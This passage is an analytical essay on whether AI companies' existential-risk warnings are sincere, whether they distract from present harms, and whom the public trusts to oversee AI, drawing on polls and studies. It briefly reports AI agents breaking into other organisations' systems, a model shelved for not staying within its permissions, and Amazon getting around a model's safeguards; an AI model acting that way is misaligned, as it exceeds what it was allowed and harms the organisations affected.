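*The Superintelligence Racket*, by Alberto Toscano in *In These Times*, points to Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, and it says that AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But American law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and shareholders can sue over any they leave out, so a company's lawyers would want that sentence in the prospectus whether or not its managers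 believed it.

### The wasted opportunity

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a safety advocacy organisation and advised Coxon before he resigned, believes the danger is real but accuses the companies of using up the political will to act on it.

It is open to question how much will there was. After Coxon's resignation, the political analyst David Shor found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the whole previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, according to figures in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a newsletter post on the reaction to the warnings.

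If Kokotajlo is right, we would expect legislators to drop or soften their own plans once the companies have offered something milder. One possible case is a leaked bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *AI #191* describes it as similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker. The bill would support his argument if Congress passed it when it would otherwise have passed the stronger one. Without that, the draft shows what Anthropic preferred, but not that it prevented a stronger law.

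### Alexander's reply

Alexander considers three cynical explanations: that the companies are advertising their products, distracting people from present harms, or seeking regulatory capture. He calls all of them "clearly false".

His first argument is that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a survey of AI researchers in which 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a research nonprofit, has spoken of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Both estimates are personal judgments, but people who no longer work for a developer have less reason to help its sales.

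He also argues that the heads of the companies held these beliefs before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, when Amodei did not yet work in technology, he took part in a debate, 62 pages long in transcript, about the strategy of people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped to make AI organisations cooperate on safety.

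That year Amodei also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to its executives that AI laboratories form a coalition, which would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

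This is good evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell shares in 2026. It also suggests that cooperation between laboratories wasn't an obvious way to make money, since an executive looking for one couldn't see it. But the story is weaker evidence about Brockman, who has since joined Altman in calling for limits on AI, because one founder's early beliefs can't establish another's.

Altman's record is more mixed. He wrote in February 2015, some months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he wrote in 2024 didn't mention extinction. Now he is warning again. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, or he may have said what suited OpenAI at each stage, even if his first warning was sincere.

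Finally, Alexander says that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and there is a lot to support this. A company that wants friendly rules can ask for them quietly, as other industries do, without telling customers that its product might kill them. The president called the danger a hoax. A national poll quoted in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, a result that a company selling AI would not want.

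The same post also argues against the marketing theory on the grounds that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about existential risk, so people who want to speak often resign first. A company spreading fear on purpose would presumably welcome their help, though it might want to control what they say. A chief executive can end his warning with a plan that suits the company, whereas Coxon used his warning to accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives.

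Alexander's argument that a plot would be stupid is strong against the claim that there was one, since somebody would have had to think it worthwhile. It is weaker against Kayser-Bril's suggestion that executives noticed an opportunity and took it. They could have believed in the danger for years, spoken about it even when that hurt them, and then found that speaking about it helped them in a particular negotiation.

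### The companies that dismiss the danger

In 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely reasoned that if fear of extinction served large technology companies, most of them would be spreading it. He looked at what the industry's leaders had said and found that, among the current heads of the largest companies, only Elon Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

The others mostly played the danger down:

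- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical".
- Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human abilities.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

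Lovely concluded that the warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind probably reflected real concern. His evidence refutes the idea that "Big Tech" as a whole invented the danger. It also fits a simpler explanation, self-interest, at least for Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all the competing AI developers and would lose sales if they all slowed down.

Toscano's article complicates the reply. Bezos of Amazon and Nadella of Microsoft played the danger down, but both companies have invested in Anthropic, as has Google. Google's $33 billion investment was worth more than $140 billion after the November listing, and Amazon's $18 billion had grown to more than $250 billion. Anthropic has also promised to pay the three companies a total of about $276 billion for computing power through the mid-2030s. Amazon can therefore profit from Anthropic's warnings, if they work, without issuing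 any itself.

Yet these investments don't make the companies act together. This year Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable. The White House learned of it and was dissatisfied with Anthropic's response, according to a column by Ross Douthat quoted in *Big AI vs. Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026).

### Motive and effect

Some of the fiercest critics accept that the warnings are sincere. Dossier calls most of the people giving them "genuinely sincere" but still says they want control. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* grants that Amodei may have good intentions, but asks who would benefit from his plan. Showing that the warnings are sincere doesn't answer these critics, because a rule affects a start-up the same way whatever its author believed.

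A sincere belief can serve an interest in at least two ways. First, people who think AI is dangerous may found a company because they would rather have careful people build it than careless ones, so their fear leads to their financial interest. Second, that interest can influence which remedy they support. Someone who believes in the danger could support a ban, public ownership, strict liability or a licence that their own company would easily obtain, so self-interest can affect the choice without anyone lying about the danger.

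Regulatory capture can also make existential risk harder to reduce. In a comment on *AI regulation is unsafe*, the researcher Richard Ngo wrote that supporters of regulation against existential risk had not thought much about this possibility. If a captured agency approved unsafe models, people who had sincerely campaigned for the agency would have made matters worse. Conversely, a cynical company could support a good law, as Philip Morris may have done.

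Companies' motives for warning about AI risk don't settle whether the risk is real. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article sceptical of most predictions of AI catastrophe, says that arguments about corporate conspiracies have crowded out careful study of the risk.

A company's motives still matter when nobody can check what it does. The chief executive's sincerity matters a great deal if the public has only the company's promise to stop a training run, but it matters little if inspectors can enter the laboratory and stop the run themselves.

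### How much a warning reveals

A warning alone is weak evidence of a firm's motive. Suppose 100 firms sincerely believe in the danger and another 100 are strategic, saying whatever benefits them. If 90 of the sincere firms and 70 of the strategic ones issue a warning, 90 of the 160 firms that warn are sincere, or 56%. The warning has raised the chance that a firm is sincere only slightly, from 50%, because both kinds of firm usually give it.

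Now suppose the firms can instead do something expensive, such as giving up a profitable product. If 90 sincere firms and only 20 strategic ones do it, 82% of the firms that do it are sincere (90 of 110). The act is more informative because strategic firms tend to avoid it.

These numbers assume that sincere firms act readily, but the expense may deter them too. If only 50 of them acted, the figure would be 71%. If 90 sincere firms acted but good publicity led 60 strategic firms to do the same, the figure would be only 60%. An act is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that strategic firms would take it less often than sincere ones, so even a very expensive act can reveal little.

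### Which acts were costly?

Most of the companies' public statements fail this test because they required little sacrifice. In June, Anthropic suggested a slowdown, but only if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it, so the suggestion didn't commit the company to doing anything on its own. Resignations such as Coxon's involve a large personal sacrifice, but they are evidence about the person who resigned. If anything, Coxon was accusing his employer of not acting on its beliefs.

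Anthropic's decision in the spring not to release its model Mythos to the public is a better candidate. The company gave up sales, at least for a while. But it also described the model's power in terms that Douthat called hype, showed it to the government and selected companies, and later released Fable, a version with safeguards. A strategic firm might have judged this approach worth the lost sales.

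OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer, and later paused training of its most advanced models. Both pauses came after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, when even a firm that cared only about its reputation would have had reason to stop.

The hardest case for the sceptics to explain is GPT-6.1 Astra. In September OpenAI shelved the model's planned October public release because it did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. If customers can leave with a click, as Doctorow himself assumes, a company that holds back its newest model risks losing them to a rival that releases one.

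But a strategic company might well have shelved the model too. Customers don't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and after the summer's break-ins another accident could have brought lawsuits and penalties. A carmaker that cancels a model with faulty brakes is protecting its customers and itself, which doesn't show that it believes cars threaten humanity. If 60 of 100 strategic firms and 90 of 100 sincere ones would have shelved the model, the decision would raise the hypothetical 50% probability that the company is sincere to 60%.

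Shelving the model is therefore better evidence that OpenAI acts on test results than that its leaders fear extinction. Their motives would be clearer if OpenAI held back a model that did exactly what customers asked, while rivals sold theirs, because it thought the next one might be impossible to control.

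## Do extinction warnings draw attention away from harms already happening?

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the warnings of September 2026 drew attention away from risks that exist today. "Once again we're talking about existential risk," she told the Associated Press. Her main example of a present risk was military AI, which people already use to kill. She also thought companies were more comfortable discussing future threats than data centres, mass surveillance or hacking incidents.

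Her objection became prominent in 2023, when a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, notes that existential risk had by then come up in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also said that exaggerated fears about existential risk must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

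The distraction claim is that existential-risk warnings reduce concern, news coverage or lawmaking about harms such as bias, job losses, surveillance, military use and the effects of data centres, compared with what there would have been without the warnings. It could be true of legislators but not of the public. It concerns the amount of attention these harms get, not their share of it. If a committee spends 20 hours a year on present harms and adds 10 hours on extinction after a warning, the share for present harms falls from 100% to 67%, but the committee still spends 20 hours on them.

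The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms fits hacking poorly, because Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for his warning. Attention to present and future harms can apparently rise together.

### Readers of alarming headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

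Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential threats from AI. Others read five about immediate dangers or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ in what they read about rather than in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. (The first study asked only about capability.)

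The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large, and the adjustment accounts for the number of effects tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
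| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimated effects on ratings of immediate harm were also positive, but only one of the six was clearly different from zero. That one came from a question that the researchers later thought had mixed up likelihood with impact.

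The remaining estimate is the best evidence for distraction. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger study in June repeated the question and found a small, insignificant increase, so the May result was more likely due to chance than to a real effect.

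Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. But they rated the two about equal in impact, which suggests that many weren't picturing the end of humanity when they answered.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or jobs. They are much weaker evidence about legislatures, because a committee has to choose which bill to debate, while a participant can give every danger a high rating. The first two studies also asked participants for rankings and invited them to sign a petition, which are closer to real choices, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. The control group had also lived through the warnings of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen many already.

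*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, likewise accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

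### The argument taken apart

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider institutions rather than readers. They reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper articles and blog posts. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and its second is that anything with those effects distracts from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

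- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that warnings caused this, and think ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear.
- **Executives dominate policy debates and push self-regulation.** Executives are prominent, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they played the risks down.
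- **Companies steer discussion towards the future.** There is little sign of a consistent pattern. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and the company took the feature offline.
- **Politicians write laws about future AI.** California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

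Swoboda and colleagues criticize the causal claims within the first premise most strongly, especially the claim about politicians, which they say the evidence contradicts. They also reject the second premise as a general rule, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They don't say which premise is weakest.

The claim about politicians now looks stronger than it did. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that California and New York both enacted laws on severe risks from frontier models later in 2025, so the governor's veto is no longer evidence that politicians resist such laws. But they may have passed them without neglecting anything else.

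A co-author of the paper works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer. The paper does concede that some distraction may occur. Work on present harms and work on extinction risk can compete for the same people's time. A developer could, for example, spend its effort removing bias from training data and do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

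### What the news covered

Existential risk doesn't take up much space in the news, though we would expect it to if warnings had pushed present harms out. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to categorize 16,312 English-language articles reporting negative effects of AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, and each could fall into several categories.

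About half the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks, chiefly economic harm and political deception. Another 32.9% covered legal and rights-related risks, with privacy and discrimination at about 13% each. Existential risks appeared in 7.2%, about one-seventh the share for societal risks. In a sample of 1,060 summaries, the model put 14.6% into an irrelevant category. Errors on that scale could change the order of the smaller categories but are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

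Environmental risks appeared in only 1.9% of articles, a quarter of the figure for existential risks. This gives some support to Shoker's concern about data centres. But the figures pool almost three years, so they can't show whether environmental coverage fell after the warnings or had always been low.

Some critics say that fear of extinction is a preoccupation of rich countries that hides harms elsewhere, such as misinformation in Kenya. African outlets gave existential risk less coverage, and societal risks more, than outlets in any other region. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that in six countries, socioeconomic and environmental harms together formed the largest category.

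There is less evidence of change over time. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), based on a fairly small set of Swedish opinion pieces, finds that these pieces emphasised short-term risks more after ChatGPT came out, and that they rarely discussed long-term ones. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) finds that three leading American newspapers emphasised AI's everyday uses and current effects over speculation about its future.

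The longest-running count, kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is of limited help here. It tracks news of AI incidents and hazards. The OECD notes that coverage of incidents has grown but fallen as a share of all AI news, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation about the same monitor, describes the share as stable. A fall in the share could mean only that journalists wrote more about new products. The monitor also counts some warnings as hazards, so a rise in its total might partly reflect more warnings. For example, one entry from December 2026 is a prediction that advanced AI could cause asset prices to collapse worldwide.

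OpenAI's own writing did change between 2021 and 2024. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on the company's website. Uses of "risk" rose from 12 to 386, and uses of "safe" and related words from 24 to 687, while only 16 of the articles contained any form of the word "ethics". These raw counts would rise if the company published more, and "safe" can refer to child safety as well as to extinction. Even so, they suggest that a developer can heavily emphasise risk and safety in its own publications without newspapers adopting the same priorities.

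### What legislators passed

American state legislatures offer the best test of whether extinction warnings distract lawmakers from present harms, because there are many legislatures and researchers sort their bills by subject. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) found in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* that a fifth of the AI bills considered in 2025 dealt with how state agencies use AI. Another 113 bills concerned consumer protection, and 91 concerned transparency and labelling. Together with child safety and biometrics, these subjects accounted for more than half of the bills, and none of them is about extinction.

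Brennen's counts of enacted laws make it possible to compare two years:

| Laws enacted by American states | 2025 | 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| All AI laws | 121 by 1 July, 159 by December | 109 |
| Data centres | 27 by 1 July, 37 by December | 28 |
| Companion chatbots | 2 in the whole year | 14 |
| Safety of frontier models | 2 in the whole year | 1 passed in Illinois, not yet in force |

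Laws on frontier models remained rare, although they should have multiplied while other AI laws declined if warnings were crowding out attention to present harms. The total did fall by about 10% from one July to the next, but laws on data centres held steady, and laws on companion chatbots, which several states passed to deal with self-harm and sexual content, increased sevenfold in half the time. The two frontier laws enacted in 2025 were about 1% of all AI laws that year. Even if each had displaced a law about a present harm, the loss would have been small, although a contested frontier bill probably takes up more of legislators' time than an ordinary one.

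Laws against bias are the exception. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. Colorado passed the leading example in 2024. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) recounts that the state's legislature replaced that law with a weaker one in May, after a federal lawsuit that the Justice Department joined and a court order that paused enforcement. Engine, which represents start-ups and has its own complaints about state rules, attributes the change to this legal and political pressure, and nothing in its account suggests that concern about extinction had distracted Colorado's legislators.

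President Trump may also have influenced legislators' choice of the other subjects. In December 2025 he ordered officials to challenge state AI laws but indicated that laws on child safety and data centres should survive. That gave legislators a reason to choose those subjects regardless of what the companies were saying.

The comparison has a more basic limit, because both years came after the 2023 warnings and the counts end before the September 2026 ones. A better test would track figures by subject from before 2023 until after September 2026. State laws also can't provide a test of Shoker's main example, because states don't decide how the armed forces use AI.

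Evidence from national governments is less complete. MIT's *AI Governance Map* covers about 1,000 documents, mostly proposals from the US federal government. MIT used a language model to sort them by risk, and reports that security weaknesses, privacy and transparency are among the risks that appear most often, while environmental harm and the concentration of power are among the rarest. Like the news figures, this shows that environmental harm gets little attention, but not that extinction warnings are the cause.

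*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what they said about threats, and control over workers made up another 19.5%. The members do discuss threats to workers, but a study restricted to work can't show whether they would have discussed them more if nobody had warned of extinction.

The effect of extinction warnings on funding is the least documented part of this question. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that funders continued to support organisations working on AI ethics and that internet searches on the subject held steady or grew. We can't infer from continued funding how much those organisations would have received without the warnings.

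### Who becomes relevant

Even if present harms lose no attention, an extinction warning can still affect who takes part in decisions, as the new state laws illustrate. Alabama's Public Service Commission will review contracts to supply electricity to large users such as data centres. Oregon lets people harmed by chatbots sue, which brings in judges and lawyers. The frontier laws in California and New York require developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents to regulators. A state that passed all these laws would not have neglected any of these harms, but only the frontier law would make developers responsible for assessing the danger.

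The same could happen at a hearing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six US Senate hearings on AI oversight, held in 2023 and 2024. One was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so present harms were on the agenda. A third was devoted to the perspectives of industry insiders. Even when senators hold a separate hearing on each subject, they can ask different people to explain each one.

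However, developers were already prominent in news about AI before any of these warnings, when coverage focused mainly on new products. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes a 2018 study of British news about AI in which 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

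## Whom does the public trust to oversee AI, and do warnings change that?

Readers can see a company's executives quoted every day without coming to trust them to oversee AI. A single survey can show that people who fear AI also distrust its makers, but not that either feeling caused the other. Repeated polls can show that opinion changed after a warning, but something else may have caused the change. To isolate the warning's effect, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns who hears it.

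### Who should write the rules?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment to ask people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The researchers varied the proposals' features at random so they could estimate how much each feature made people more likely to choose a proposal.

The survey covered 14,239 adults in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three about AI in the workplace, three about AI in policing and three about AI in warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

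The aim mattered most. People were 12.5 percentage points likelier to choose a proposal if it was meant to strengthen safety. They were only 2.9 points likelier to choose it if government rather than technology firms would develop it, a little under a quarter of the effect of safety. The preference for government also varied a lot between countries:

| Country | Effect of government rather than firms developing the rules | Clearly different from zero? |
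|---|---|---|
| China | +10.5 points | Yes |
| Germany | +5.7 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | +5.2 | Yes |
| United States | +2.8 | Yes |
| India | +1.6 | No |
| Brazil | −2.6 | Yes |
| South Africa | −3.0 | No |

Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. South Africans did too, by a similar margin, but that estimate is less certain because it gives a lot of weight to a small number of less educated respondents. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private regulators in countries where the state is less equipped to govern complex technology.

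People preferred government by 4.6 points when the rules covered policing and by 3.4 points when they covered warfare, but showed no clear preference when they covered the workplace. Police forces and armies already belong to the state, which may be why people wanted the state to write those rules. Private companies build frontier models and sell them mostly to other companies and consumers, so the workplace may be the closest comparison to frontier AI. If so, the average of 2.9 points overstates how much people would prefer government as its regulator.

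There is another reason to treat that average with caution. The preference for government was 4.0 points stronger in the second set of questions that a person answered than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third. For the average to come out at 2.9, it must have been only about half a point in the first set. Many respondents probably had no firm opinion about who should regulate AI when they started, and developed one as they went along. They also picked whichever proposal came first 55.8% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered about four times as much as who would develop it. (The order was random, so this habit doesn't bias the other results.)

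Participants in the experiment were asked only who should develop the rules, and were given only two possible regulators. The results therefore cover the power to set standards, but not testing, verification or enforcement.

### Do people who see more risk prefer a different regulator?

The critics' argument against the warnings works only if fear makes people turn to the companies, as the only ones who understand the danger. Supporters of regulation often assume that frightened people turn to government. Lundgren and Tallberg asked all respondents, before they made their choices, whether AI was more of an opportunity or more of a risk to society, so that the choices of the two groups could be compared.

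People who saw AI as a risk had a much stronger preference for safety over innovation. But Lundgren and Tallberg write in their supplement that preferences about who should regulate, and at what level, were "less affected by risk perceptions". So people who worry more about AI differ from others mainly in what they want rules to achieve, and much less in whom they want to write them. This gives little support to the critics, and little more to the idea that worried people turn to government.

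The same survey suggests an explanation. People who saw more risk in AI tended to trust both technology companies and their government less, and somebody who trusts neither has little reason to move from one to the other. The correlation with perceived risk was −0.37 for trust in technology companies and −0.26 for trust in government, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

People can also trust a company without wanting it to write the rules. In most of the seven countries, people had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, yet on average they still chose government to develop the rules. Even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government. A warning could therefore make a chief executive look honest and well informed without making people want him to oversee AI.

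These findings are correlational. People were randomly assigned the proposals they saw, but not their views on how risky AI is, and they may think AI is risky because they distrust the companies that make it. The question about risk also didn't mention extinction, so someone worried about losing a job could have given the same answer as someone worried about the end of humanity.

One comparison comes from the randomised part of the study. If thinking about safety makes people want a public regulator, they should prefer government more strongly when a proposal is about safety than when it is about innovation. They did, but only by 1.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

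Education and status seem to have made a bigger difference than fear. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The preference for government was 8.6 points stronger in the first group, three times the average effect in the whole sample. It was also stronger among people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI. The researchers hadn't planned either comparison in advance, so both need repeating. If they hold up, the people with the most influence over policy are also the least willing to leave the rules to companies.

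### How the choices in a poll affect the answer

In American polls, support for having companies oversee AI ranges from a small minority to a slight majority, depending on which choices the pollster offers. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (June 2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, made voters choose between government and companies. For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked respondents to pick the three bodies they most trusted from a list. Gallup asked who should create the rules and accepted more than one answer.

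| Pollster | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI | Government-led or company-led safety standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Navigator Research | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of those listed 17% |
| Gallup | Who should create the rules? | The US government 54%, companies working together 53%, each company for itself 16% |

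The public favors government over companies by a wide margin when those are the only choices for overseeing AI. When independent experts are an option, they rank well ahead of a new federal agency. About half of Americans accept rules that companies write together, but very few want each company to write its own. These findings are compatible, since most people seem willing to let companies take part in oversight as long as no company judges itself.

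People's answers also depend on which power they are asked about. Gallup's respondents were split over who should write the rules, but 72% said that independent experts should run safety tests. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (July 2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before release and 80% favoured federal authority to block a risky one. Together, these answers suggest that the public would share out the writing of standards, give testing to outsiders, and let government stop a dangerous model. No single poll asked about all three powers, so we don't know how many people hold all three views.

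The phrase "independent experts" is also attractive, but it doesn't specify who would choose the experts, who would pay them, or whether a company could refuse to let them in. A respondent who picked it might be dismayed to learn that the developer would hire the experts.

Poll results also depend on how the question describes government. In December 2025, Fox News found voters divided between having Congress take control of AI development and having the technology industry monitor itself. Congress is much less popular than "government-led standards", which may explain a good part of the difference from the AIPI result six months later.

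Many people also judge the government by who is running it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February more Democrats than Republicans doubted that the US government could regulate AI effectively, reversing the earlier pattern. Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77% of Democrats thought government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 53% of Republicans. A Democrat who wants strict rules but distrusts President Trump's officials has a good reason to choose independent experts, so some of the support for experts over a federal agency could disappear after an election.

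The polls also offer a rough check on whether more worried groups prefer a particular kind of overseer. In AIPI's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were concerned about AI, against 41% of those under 35, and Fox News found that voters over 65 preferred Congress. This suggests that worry goes with support for public control. But women, who were more anxious about AI than men in Navigator Research's poll (45% to 34%), preferred in the Fox News poll that the industry monitor itself, which suggests the opposite. These comparisons combine different polls from different months, but they fit the seven-country finding that fear of AI does little to predict whom people want to regulate it.

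### What Americans thought after the September warnings

Many Americans suspected AI companies of seeking power for themselves well before Amodei's essay. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) gave American adults a list of aims that AI companies might have in encouraging the use of AI. 78% said the companies were trying to "give themselves more power", though 71% also said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. In July, Verasight found that 43% thought rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. The rest presumably saw a mixture or weren't sure.

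Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports a more direct comparison, from a time when Anthropic and the government were disputing the safety of a new model. Americans were twice as likely to trust the government as Anthropic to judge whether a model was safe. Anthropic warns about its own technology more than almost any other developer, so the result counts against the theory that warnings build credibility. But the question was about Anthropic judging its own product, and people may want an independent assessment even if they think the company is honest. A better comparison would have included a developer that plays down the danger.

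Three national polls followed within two weeks of Amodei's essay. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online in the four days to 20 September, and The Straits Times reported the results in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. About 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Slowing AI development would be a good thing according to 55%, while 13% thought it would be bad. Yet 73% worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Many lacked confidence in the companies' ability to regulate themselves, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

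This combination is a problem for both sides of the argument about motives. People evidently heard a warning from AI companies and agreed with much of it, but did not conclude that those companies should be in charge. The poll can't show whether people would have trusted the companies even less without the warning.

YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) in the same week, between 16 and 18 September. Respondents tended to think AI companies wouldn't manage the technology responsibly by themselves, but still wanted companies and government to share responsibility, much as Gallup's respondents did. Very few wanted AI development to stop completely.

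According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September and found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could pose an existential threat to humanity, and that 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies.

Those two figures imply that most Americans who are concerned about an existential threat from AI distrust the AI company leaders who warn about it. The 27% who weren't concerned could account for at most 27 points of the 74% who distrusted the leaders, so at least 47 points must come from the 73% who were concerned. That means at least 64% of concerned people distrusted the leaders, and the true share is probably higher.

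That is still a correlation, and it doesn't show whether concerned people are more or less distrustful than everyone else. It also concerns the leaders' general trustworthiness, not their role in regulation. A patient may distrust a drug company and still think its chemists should help write the manufacturing rules.

### Did opinion change?

Americans gave AI higher priority after the September warnings than before them. In Navigator Research's polls, the share who put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Support for more regulation rose by six points between December and October, to 66%.

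The rise began before the September warnings, and OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face in July. It sped up after the warnings, which may have contributed, but candidates in the November elections were also campaigning on data centres and jobs. Either way, these figures measure attention and the demand for regulation, not whether people came to prefer a different regulator.

Opinion of AI itself barely moved. Between August and September, the share of Americans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Large majorities had wanted government involved long before that. In an August 2025 Ipsos poll, 68% said government should regulate AI for public safety, and 67% expected AI to have consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control (*Most Americans support government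 regulation of AI*, 2025). If two-thirds of people already expect to lose control of AI, another warning can persuade only a limited number more.

Differences between polls don't necessarily show a change in public trust. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to engage the public in the risks of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. It found that 42% thought AI developers didn't have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Quinnipiac's figure for distrust fifteen months later was 74%. The difference could come entirely from the countries and the questions. Four of Seismic's five countries were European, and Seismic asked about developers' intentions when they build models, while Quinnipiac asked about their leaders. To detect a change in whom people trust as overseers, pollsters would have to ask the same question about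 overseers before and after a warning.

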